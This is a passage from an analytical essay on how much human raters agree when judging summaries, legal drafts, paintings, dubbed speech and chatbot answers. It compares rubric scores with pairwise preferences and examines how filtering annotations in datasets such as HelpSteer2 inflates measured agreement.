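| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Rating summaries clause by clause reduced the spread of scores in every case. The largest drop, for the story summaries, is the least trustworthy because Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary ratings from an earlier project with different raters. For the biomedical summaries, they collected both sets of ratings themselves, and the spread fell by 38% and 21%.

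Even that reduction comes partly from averaging. A summary of about 200 words probably has around 20 clauses. If raters marked clauses at random, with each clause having an 80% chance of being marked faithful, the standard deviation of their scores would be only about 9 points. Raters' scores can therefore be close even when they disagree about many individual clauses.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that raters can agree about clauses. The researchers inserted errors into 50 clauses and left another 50 unchanged. Without help finding the relevant part of the story, raters judged the clauses correctly 93% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Kappa is easy to interpret here because half of the clauses were wrong. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make.

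The case for judging only part of a text is also stronger here than in the medical study. Scores based on half of the clauses had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, while the overlap in clauses alone would produce roughly 0.5 to 0.7. However, using half of the clauses increased the standard deviation between raters by 30–40%.

Krishna and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to qualities such as coherence or whether a summary covers the important points. The physicians' ratings of relevance suggest that this caution was justified.

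Raters who judge small units still need to see the rest of the text. Most of Krishna and colleagues' raters said they had to read the entire source, even when software highlighted passages. Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues found that raters of translations agreed more about whole documents when they could see the full document on screen, but took considerably longer (*On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs*, 2021).

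### Falling back on taste

A loose criterion may leave raters relying on preferences they had before they started. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tested this with news summaries by having crowd workers from the same pool rate them in four ways:

| What raters did | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Rated how good the summary seemed, without seeing the article | 0.35 |
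| Rated how well it captured the article's key points | 0.22 |
| Rated how similar it was to a reference summary | 0.27 |
| Checked whether it contained each fact from the reference summary | 0.75 |

Raters agreed less when they could see the article than when they couldn't. The written criterion for the second group of ratings was that a summary should contain all of the important points and only those. But raters still had to decide for themselves which points were important, just as they had to interpret the one-sentence definition of hate speech.

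Their decisions closely matched their first impressions. Across 12 summarisation systems, average scores given with and without the article had a correlation of 0.926, and both rose with the length of the summaries. The correlation was weaker for individual summaries, at 0.526. A well-written summary may also be more likely to cover the key points, so we would expect some correlation even from careful raters.

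Liu and colleagues therefore looked more closely at four raters who had each judged around 20 articles. A rater's score after seeing the article correlated at 0.404 with the same rater's score without it, but at only 0.188 with the other raters' scores for the same task. The sample is small, but the result suggests that ratings under the loose criterion depended more on the rater's own taste than on a shared reading of the article.

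Raters had much less room for personal preference when they checked single facts. The researchers wrote the list of facts, which took about 150 hours, and raters only had to say whether each fact was in the summary. The length-adjusted scores had almost no correlation with the ratings of how well a summary captured the key points (−0.093 across systems).

Agreement was high because raters no longer had to judge what was important. They only checked whether each summary contained facts from the reference summaries. When asked how well the summaries captured the key points, raters gave the references an average of 2.94 out of 5, the lowest score of any source in that comparison, and gave GPT-3 the highest, 3.76. But GPT-3 came last among the four models when raters checked for facts from the references.

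## Lawyers judging legal drafts by rubric and by preference

The physicians who rated medical answers had written criteria under both methods, so their ratings can't show how experts judge without them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal drafts both by scoring them against a rubric and by choosing the better of two drafts without one.

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a collection that the legal AI company Harvey based on the work of large law firms. In one task, the drafter had to revise an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and in another, to prepare questions for jury selection. Other legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with between 2 and 26 criteria, some awarding points and others deducting them.

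Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large US firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited the other 40 and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. The median lawyer had ten years of experience.

Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote all the drafts. For each draft, the researchers told it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on all six of the same qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance). They generated 50 drafts per level for each task and treated the intended quality order as the correct ranking. As a check, a legal expert reviewed the drafts and another model, GPT-5.4, compared them in pairs. GPT-5.4 chose the "excellent" draft over the "good" one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the "good" draft over the "intermediate" one in 67 of 100.

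For each task, a lawyer received one draft at each level. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better draft in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, so nobody used both on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

### Two ways to measure success

One of the two outcome measures is the share of individual comparisons in which the lawyer favoured the draft meant to be better, either by choosing it or by giving it a higher rubric score. Equal rubric scores count as half. The share was 66.9% with preferences and 54.2% with rubrics, where guessing would give 50%.

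The other measure pools all the lawyers' judgements on a task. For rubrics, Yang and colleagues averaged the scores at each level. For preferences, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the same tool that turns paired choices between essays into a scale. Each method then ranks the three levels, and Spearman's rank correlation compares that ranking with the intended one. For three ranks without ties, the formula is

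correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4.

A perfect ranking scores 1, a ranking with two adjacent items swapped scores 0.5, and a reversed ranking scores −1. Random rankings average 0. Across the 30 tasks, the mean score was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics.

Preferences were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. With three drafts, the lawyers gave either three rubric scores or three pairwise preferences, so they had the same material to read either way.

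### Why one gap looks so much larger

For the same judgements, the gap is 0.758 in rank correlation but 12.7 percentage points in win rate. Part of the difference comes from scale. Guessing gives a win rate of 50% and a correlation of 0, while perfect performance gives 100% and 1. Doubling the win rate and subtracting 1 puts it on a scale similar to the correlation's and doubles the gap to about 0.25.

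Pooling accounts for most of the rest. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 preferences. If each preference independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 lawyers would be right about 93% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority of three. The 0.908 therefore depends heavily on how many lawyers took part.

| | Preferences | Rubrics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgements in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% | 12.7 points |
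| Same, rescaled so that guessing is 0 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 91% | 57% | 34 points |
| Same, rescaled so that guessing is 0 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 |

Pooling improved the rubric ratings very little. Yang and colleagues point out that the average converges on the order the rubric produces, which may not be the intended one.

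Both gaps are statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.494 to 1.021 for the correlation and 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points for the win rate. The correlation gap matters more to a developer ranking models from thousands of pooled judgements, while the win rate gap matters more to someone who wants one lawyer's opinion on two drafts. A lawyer who picks the intended draft two times in three is only a modest help to that person.

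### Why the rubrics barely separated the drafts

In about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons, drafts at different levels received the same number of points. For example, two drafts that both name the correct filing form would score the same on a criterion that checks for it. When "excellent" drafts were compared with "intermediate" ones, the "excellent" draft scored higher in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%.

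Yang and colleagues suggest that legal work has qualities, such as persuasive force and strategic judgement, that experienced lawyers recognise but struggle to list in advance. Sadler makes a similar argument against preset criteria. Yang and colleagues found some support for this idea when they examined five of the rubrics. Of the 84 items, 67 matched one of the six qualities that the researchers had varied, but most of those matched completeness, so a draft could be much better on nuance and score almost no higher.

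Another possibility is that the intended order was partly wrong. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the points it awarded rose from 9.4 for "intermediate" drafts to 9.9 and then 10.3 for "excellent" ones, but its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving net scores of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. A more ambitious draft has more room for mistakes, and a client might reasonably prefer a plainer one with fewer. But deductions don't explain much of the lawyers' own result. Excluding them raised the share of tasks on which rubric scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" only from 57% to 63%.

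The results by experience also raise doubts about the answer key. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice preferred the intended draft 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 or more. One would expect senior lawyers to recognise better legal work at least as well as junior ones. Only seven lawyers were in the most senior group, so this could be chance, but they may also have valued something other than what the researchers asked the model to vary. Measured by win rates, the advantage of preferences was smallest in the most senior group, at five points, although Yang and colleagues say it looked more consistent among highly experienced lawyers.

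### Reversing the lengths

The biggest problem with the main result is that the draft meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. The typical "excellent" draft was about twice as long as the "intermediate" draft for the same task. A rater who always picked the longer draft would have scored higher than every lawyer in the study.

The lawyers didn't do that, since they chose the longer draft only about two-thirds of the time. The size of the gap in length didn't seem to matter much either, as they chose the intended draft in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of those with the largest. But they may still have used length as a rough cue. At 250 words a minute, 1.9 minutes is enough to read about 480 words, and in half of the pairs one draft was at least 595 words longer than the other. Although the lawyers had often seen one or both drafts in an earlier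 comparison, many must have skimmed.

Yang and colleagues tested the role of length by asking 12 of the lawyers to return and judge 300 of their pairs again. The "excellent" draft stayed the same. The model rewrote the weaker draft to a new target length,

target = 2 × (length of the "excellent" draft) − (original length of the weaker draft).

If the "excellent" draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version of the weaker draft would have about 1,300. It would then be about 300 words longer than the "excellent" draft instead of 300 words shorter.

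| Share preferring the "excellent" draft | Pairs | When it was longer | When it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against "intermediate" | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Against "good" | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All pairs | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The lawyers went from preferring the "excellent" draft to slightly preferring the other one. To estimate how much of the original advantage came from length, Yang and colleagues split it into two parts. L is the part linked to length, and Q is everything else. They assume that reversing the lengths flips L and leaves Q alone:

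70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 points. Adding them gives Q = 7.0 points. About two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage is therefore associated with length. The estimate of Q is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

The calculation works only if the rewritten drafts differ from the originals only in length, which is unlikely. A model told to write almost twice as much will probably add useful analysis, padding, or both. If the extra material improved the weaker drafts and cut the true difference in quality by 10 points, the same win rates would imply that quality originally contributed 12.0 points and length 8.3. If padding instead made the weaker drafts worse and widened the difference by 10 points, quality would have originally contributed only 2.0 points and length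 18.3.

Even a perfect estimate of L wouldn't measure bias, because a draft may be longer for good reasons. A memo that covers every relevant clause takes more words than one that misses half of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they can't say how much of L comes from lawyers rewarding thoroughness rather than bulk.

The follow-up tested only preferences, so it doesn't show how rubrics would compare on drafts of equal length. The estimate implies that lawyers would prefer the "excellent" draft about 57% of the time if length favoured neither draft. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics in the main experiment, although the figures come from different sets of drafts and the rubric figure isn't adjusted for length. I'd guess that preferences would keep some advantage, but a much smaller one than the original comparison suggests.

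All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested as judges matched the intended order more often with preferences than with rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 89% with preferences. The models judged the same drafts as the lawyers, so their results don't resolve the question about length.

### What the study says about reliability

Preferences matched the intended order of the drafts better than rubric scores did, but that doesn't show that lawyers agreed with one another more when they gave preferences. The researchers drew each lawyer's drafts at random from 50 versions, so different lawyers rarely judged the same draft or pair. Lawyers scored the same draft with a rubric in 206 cases, with a reliability of 0.442, but judged the same pair of drafts in only three.

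For preferences, Yang and colleagues instead grouped the judgements by task and by the pair of quality levels being compared. One group might contain every choice between an "excellent" and a "good" memo on employee shares, although nearly every lawyer in it had read different memos. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in the group 66.2% of the time, and two lawyers picked at random from a group agreed 55.3% of the time.

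Both figures add almost nothing to the win rate. If every lawyer picks the intended draft 66.9% of the time, independently of everyone else, two lawyers will agree on

0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7%

of choices, which is slightly more than they actually did. And since the majority nearly always favoured the intended draft, matching the majority was almost the same thing as picking that draft. Lawyers who read the same two drafts might agree much more than this, because drafts at the same level also differ from each other. So it would be a mistake to put 66.2% next to 0.442 and call either method more reliable.

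In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors made 2,918 blind choices between answers to questions that students might ask in office hours. The answers came from the professors themselves and from two AI systems. When at least two professors saw the same pair, with one answer from Google's Gemini and one from a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and 65% on hypotheticals and points of doctrine.

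Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors share a professional standard, not just a general liking for the AI's answers. However, Gemini won about 76% of its comparisons with professors, and two people who each independently chose it at that rate would agree 63% of the time. Against this rough baseline, agreement was well above chance on policy questions but only slightly above it elsewhere. Longer answers also tended to win, though length and style together didn't fully explain the AI systems' lead.

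*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) describes legal quality as contested, meaning that experts may reasonably disagree about which response is better. The benchmark collects preferences from several lawyers, and Guha lists building a separate ranking of models for each lawyer as one research problem. Such rankings would treat differences between lawyers' quality norms as part of the data.

### The effect of pairing by itself

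The rubric method had lawyers score drafts one at a time against written criteria, while the preference method had them compare two drafts using their own criteria. The better result for preferences could therefore come from the pairing, the freedom to use their own criteria, or both.

Each lawyer scored one draft at every level, so a harsh lawyer lowered all three averages equally. Pairing therefore can't have helped here by removing differences in strictness, as it often does. Reading drafts side by side might still have helped the lawyers notice differences they would have missed when reading them separately.

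Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, varied only whether paintings were judged singly or in pairs. Fifteen specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Two days after finishing, they began comparing pairs of the same paintings on the same five criteria, with ties allowed. They could consult written descriptions of the criteria throughout.

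The researchers turned each specialist's judgements into a ranking of the 50 paintings of one type, then measured agreement between the five rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.795 for paired comparisons and 0.697 for single ratings. Pooling affects this result too, because each painting appeared in about 24 of a specialist's comparisons but received only one rating per criterion, so the ranking from comparisons contains less random error.

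A fairer test converts the ratings into choices. If a specialist gave one painting a 4 and another a 3, that counts as preferring the first, and equal scores count as a tie. On the same pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. All five specialists agreed on 42.4% of pairs in the direct comparisons and 28.7% in the converted ratings.

Pairing raised agreement even though the people, paintings and criteria stayed the same, but kappa rose by only about 0.07. Some of that gain may come from the coarse rating scale, since a specialist who slightly preferred one of two good paintings might still have given both a 4. The specialists also did all their ratings first, so they knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. Zhao and colleagues recognise that the rest period may not have removed this familiarity.

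For paintings, the gain from pairing tended to be larger for overall quality and artistic conception than for colour. If the same holds in law, pairing would help most with the broad judgements that lawyers gave in the preference condition. But the painting results measure specialists' agreement with each other, while the lawyers' results measure agreement with an intended order, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over directly.

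Comparing the paintings in pairs also took far longer than rating them, at about 108 hours of specialists' time versus about 7. With three drafts per task, the lawyers had only three pairs to compare, but 50 paintings make 1,225 possible pairs, and each specialist compared half of them.

### Comparing pairs one criterion at a time

Raters can also compare two items on each criterion separately, as the painting specialists did. This keeps the benefits of comparing in pairs and records some of the reasons for a verdict. Yang and colleagues similarly propose using rubrics to inform comparisons rather than to produce scores.

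Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SPEECHCRITIC*, used this format for dubbed speech. Listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of the line. They first chose the better version overall, with no ties allowed. They then compared the two on five criteria, with ties allowed. Three criteria were how well the versions matched the original speaker's voice, emotion and timing, and the other two were pronunciation and technical faults such as noise. Most pairs received judgements from three listeners.

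To find out whether the criteria could account for the overall verdicts, the researchers gave each version a simple score. For each criterion, they calculated

(votes for A − votes for B) / number of listeners,

and then added the five results with equal weight. Suppose all three listeners prefer A's pronunciation, two prefer B's emotion and one prefers A's, and everyone calls the other criteria ties. The total is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, which points to A.

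The equal-weight score predicted the majority's overall choice for 93.0% of 302 Japanese pairs. The researchers fitted a simple curve to turn scores into probabilities and tested it on pairs they had held back. Letting the weights vary between criteria didn't help, giving 92.1%. For 293 Spanish pairs, the equal-weight score was right 82.6% of the time. The Spanish listeners also agreed less with one another. Based on the numbers of unanimous and split votes, two listeners chose the same overall winner about 65% of the time for Spanish, compared with 73% for Japanese.

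Ties are a simpler explanation for this result than listeners weighing the five criteria equally. On the Japanese test set, 55% of the verdicts on individual criteria were ties, and for technical faults the majority called a tie in 88% of pairs. If two versions differ only in pronunciation, any set of positive weights gives the same winner. Pairs with more conflicts between criteria would be a harder test.

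The score also combines three listeners' ratings before it is used for prediction, so it doesn't show that the listeners shared a standard of quality. Huo and colleagues say their results don't show that the five criteria are complete or that listeners reach an overall verdict by adding them up.

The order of the questions may also have inflated the 93.0%. Listeners who have just picked A as the winner have a reason to say A also has the better voice and timing. The instructions told them to judge each criterion independently and said that the overall winner could lose on some of them, but this may not be enough to prevent a halo effect. Asking about the criteria first would avoid this particular problem.

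Raters' judgments on one criterion can influence their judgments on another, even when they give no overall verdict. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared pairs of long literature surveys separately on outline, content and references. The survey that won on content also won on outline 69.4% of the time, but the verdicts on content and references matched only 55.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that headings and section titles swayed the experts' view of the content. But the overlap could be partly real, because a writer who understands a subject well may produce both better content and a better outline. Giving experts the same text with good and bad headings could show whether headings change their verdicts on content.

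## Chatbot feedback from contract raters

Lawyers and physicians are too expensive to judge every kind of chatbot answer, so developers buy much of their feedback from data companies that hire many contract raters. Developers rarely publish the raters' instructions or the number of ratings they discarded. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes both for a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA built to train reward models.

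About 1,000 raters in the United States worked on the dataset through the data company Scale AI, which didn't want their pay published. The finished version has 10,681 requests, each with two scored answers. Most of the requests came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and language models wrote about 94% of the answers.

### The HelpSteer2 rubric

Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

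- helpfulness, or how useful the answer is overall
- correctness, including whether anything is missing
- coherence, or whether the answer is clear and consistent
- complexity, from words a child would know to an expert's vocabulary
- verbosity, from succinct to long-winded

Every level has a written description. A 3 for correctness, for example, allows a small amount of missing information but nothing misleading.

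The guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so this rubric includes a holistic judgement alongside the separate criteria. The complexity and verbosity ratings describe an answer without judging its quality. A 4 for verbosity means the answer is long for what the user asked, whether because of repetition or useful detail.

In the released data, helpfulness scores correlated at 0.943 with correctness and 0.060 with verbosity. Raters may have judged helpfulness almost entirely by correctness, but a halo effect could also have inflated the correlation between the two scores.

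Some of the examples in the guidelines settle questions of taste. In one, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. A bare "No" scores 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same content scores 3.

### Agreement before and after filtering

At least three raters scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it. Answers had an average of 3.41 raters, which implies that about a fifth of them had five.

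Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (average squared gap between ratings paired at random).

A gap of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a gap of 1.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
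| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Released data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Between the first two stages, the researchers and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns in a conversation and how to rate helpfulness when a request is unclear. They also kept only the three ratings for each answer that agreed most closely. Scale AI had at least two people review every annotation and removed the work of raters whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others.

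For the released data, the researchers dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. In all, they and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations. Dropping the outlying ratings and the most disputed samples would account for only about 20%, so Scale AI's quality checks probably led to most of the deletions.

The last step didn't change anyone's understanding of the guidelines, so the rise from 0.706 to 0.791 is entirely due to deletion. The filter used only helpfulness ratings, and kappa for complexity and verbosity, which have little to do with helpfulness, rose by only about 0.01.

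It is harder to tell how much each change contributed to the earlier rise in agreement. About 29% of the samples were conversations with several turns, so clearing up confusion about earlier turns could explain why kappa for coherence more than doubled. Agreement on complexity and verbosity also rose, and choosing the ratings that were closest on helpfulness probably wouldn't have raised it much. But removing careless raters could have had the same effect as better understanding, and the researchers don't report agreement after the clarifications alone. The increase of 0.241 for helpfulness is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of shared understanding.

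Keeping only the closest ratings can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always match, and keeping only those three gives a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale and when only some answers get extra raters, but it still raises measured agreement.

*Diverging Preferences* gives a kappa of only 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with all of the annotations kept. The researchers turned each rater's scores into a preference by subtracting one answer's helpfulness from the other's, and the 0.389 seems to describe these preferences, not the scores themselves. Subtraction lowers kappa because it removes some of the quality that the two answers share but keeps the random error in both scores. As a rough guide,

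kappa for differences = (k − c) / (1 − c),

where k is the kappa for single scores and c is the correlation between the scores of two answers to the same request.

A correlation of just 0.12 would lower the original 0.465 to 0.39, whereas lowering 0.706 to 0.39 would take a correlation of 0.52. In practice both correlations would need to be somewhat higher, because subtraction also cancels differences in raters' strictness. The 0.389 is therefore about what one would expect from the first, unfiltered scores, and it doesn't really conflict with the 0.791.

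The low kappa for coherence in the released data, 0.428, has a different explanation. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, so the answers differed too little in coherence for the scores to separate them reliably, as with the shortlisted grant proposals. If each released score is the average of three ratings, the published spreads imply that two raters typically differed by roughly 0.9 points on coherence, about the same as on helpfulness.

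### Preferences on the same answers

After scoring the two answers, the same raters said which they preferred. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released these judgements in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters marked the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a short justification. They couldn't call a tie, but could reject both answers as invalid.

These raters also had guidelines, so their judgement wasn't purely holistic. They were to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal.

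| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| Three closest ratings kept, widely split pairs removed | 0.843 |
| Pairs with an average preference near zero also removed | 0.878 |

Deletion alone raised kappa by 0.389, more than the total rise for helpfulness in HelpSteer2, since no one clarified the guidelines or retrained raters between these stages. About two-thirds of the pairs remained.

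Suppose five raters score a pair of answers −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer and positive numbers the second. The three closest ratings are 2, 2 and 3, so the released data would show a clear preference for the second answer with almost perfect agreement. It would leave out the ratings from the two people who thought the first answer was much better.

Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that the final kappa for preferences, 0.878, is higher than the 0.791 for helpfulness scores. But they removed more of the difficult cases from the preferences, and removing pairs near the middle of the scale also raises kappa by making the remaining pairs differ more from each other. Before filtering, the figures were 0.489 and 0.465, so there is little sign that raters agreed much more in one format than in the other.

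Preferences did capture some finer distinctions. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed an overall preference in 45.5% of cases.

### Reward models trained on each format

Wang and colleagues then trained some reward models on the scores and others on the preferences, all from the same base model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score one answer above another.

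| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Scores on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0% |
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences, with strong ones counting more | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores first, then preferences with strong ones counting more | 93.7% |

The best model trained only on scores and the best one trained only on preferences were 0.3 percentage points apart. Using all five attributes was slightly worse than using the overall helpfulness score alone. These gaps are too small to rank the formats with much confidence, especially because the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report.

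Filtering seemed to matter more. The best model's score in the table fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when the researchers put back the pairs that had widely split the raters, and to 92.3% when they also used every rating instead of the three closest to each other. In the early summarisation project, however, dropping raters with poorer agreement didn't improve the reward model.

However, RewardBench can't measure the downsides of filtering, because each task has one answer marked as better and a model's score doesn't drop when it ignores a minority that prefers the other one.

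### Why raters prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* examines the disagreements that filtering removes. Besides HelpSteer2, it covers MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each compared by four raters who could call a tie. Weighted kappa for MultiPref was 0.268. Raters favoured different answers in about 39% of its pairs, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

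The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two layouts for a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
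| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Two styles of refusal | Rejecting the premise of a prejudiced question, with or without an apology | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
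| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that disagreement comes mostly from individual taste and unclear requests, and less from error. More than 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified request.

This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the chatbots' answers and didn't ask the raters. Many pairs of answers differ in length or format, including pairs on which everyone agrees. To show that length divides raters, the researchers should also check how often it differs in undisputed pairs. They also can't tell from the answers whether a rater was paying attention.

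Length plays a smaller role in raters' written reasons. HelpSteer2-Preference used a language model to sort its raters' justifications by topic, and found that 61.4% discussed correctness and 23.6% discussed length. But these justifications came from raters who agreed with the final verdict, so they may be little help in explaining why the others disagreed.

Attempts to predict the splits give better evidence that they aren't just noise. If raters split mainly because two answers were nearly equal in quality, a small gap between the answers' rewards should help identify the disputed pairs. Using that gap, ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance at picking out pairs on which raters had strong, opposite preferences. A model trained to predict the whole range of raters' scores did better on HelpSteer2, scoring 0.648 where guessing gives 0.5. Something in the text therefore helps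 predict when raters will split, though not very accurately.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether there is always a preference to record. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they may answer differently when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four types:

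- non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference but answers anyway
- constructed preferences, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out
- measurement artefacts, which come from confusion about the task or its wording
- genuine preferences

They suggest testing responses by repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing answers to different items that involve the same value. A genuine preference should usually produce consistent answers in all four tests.

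The researchers applied some of these tests to two existing datasets with ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

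These percentages describe only cases the researchers had already identified as inconsistent. Among all pairs of identical or very similar items that one person rated, about 80% had scores within 15 points of each other. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which content people could reasonably have preferences about.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

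Removing the less consistent half of raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Removing people at random would also change some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure. But the less consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so removing them would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

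Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency would then select raters partly for strictness, and the flipped verdicts would reflect how strictly they judge harm as well as how carefully they rate. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve reward models.

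The two accounts of disagreement conflict less than they seem to. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they worry most about ambiguous requests and questions of value. Many of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 fall into those two categories. Repeat ratings would help show how many of those raters had a stable preference for short answers.

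### Which disagreements a rubric could remove

Written criteria are most likely to help when raters understand the same word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Consistency tests would miss this difference because each rater would repeat their own verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question instead, and a clear definition might be enough.

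A rubric could also reduce disagreement over errors. HelpSteer2's raters ticked boxes for incorrect and missing information, and were told in the preference guidelines to search the internet when unsure. But errors contributed to only 14% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so perfect fact-checking would leave most disputes unresolved.

Raters need a policy for unclear requests and refusals. A developer could decide that a chatbot should ask what the user meant, or that it should never suggest hitting a pet. Raters could then apply the rule without agreeing with it, as raters do in prescriptive hate-speech labelling.

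Length, format and complexity are partly matters of taste, but a rubric can still remove much of the disagreement by asking raters to describe these features rather than judge them. To rate verbosity, raters in HelpSteer2 only had to say how long-winded an answer was, so one who loves detail and one who hates it could give the same score. Wang and colleagues, rather than the raters, then decided how much each score counted. In 2024, they searched for the weights that gave the best results on RewardBench. For their largest model, they chose 0.74 for correctness, 0.30 for helpfulness and −0.33 for verbosity, so verbosity lowered an answer's overall score.

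Written criteria do less to reduce disagreement about aesthetic taste. Raters can use a rubric to check whether a recipe sounds like "Jabberwocky" and still disagree about whether they enjoy it.

When raters have no real opinion about an item (a non-attitude), a rubric could produce agreement without measuring any preference. Raters could all learn to give "Hi there!" a 3, but leaving such items out would take less work. Constructed preferences, which raters form while judging, might become steadier if a rubric drew every rater's attention to the same considerations. Testing that would require raters to judge the same items twice, with and without the rubric.

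### Experts comparing research reports

A more recent dataset gives some idea of how much raters still disagree after careful preparation. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared pairs of long reports that AI systems had written to answer research questions. At least three of them judged each of the 5,651 pairs.

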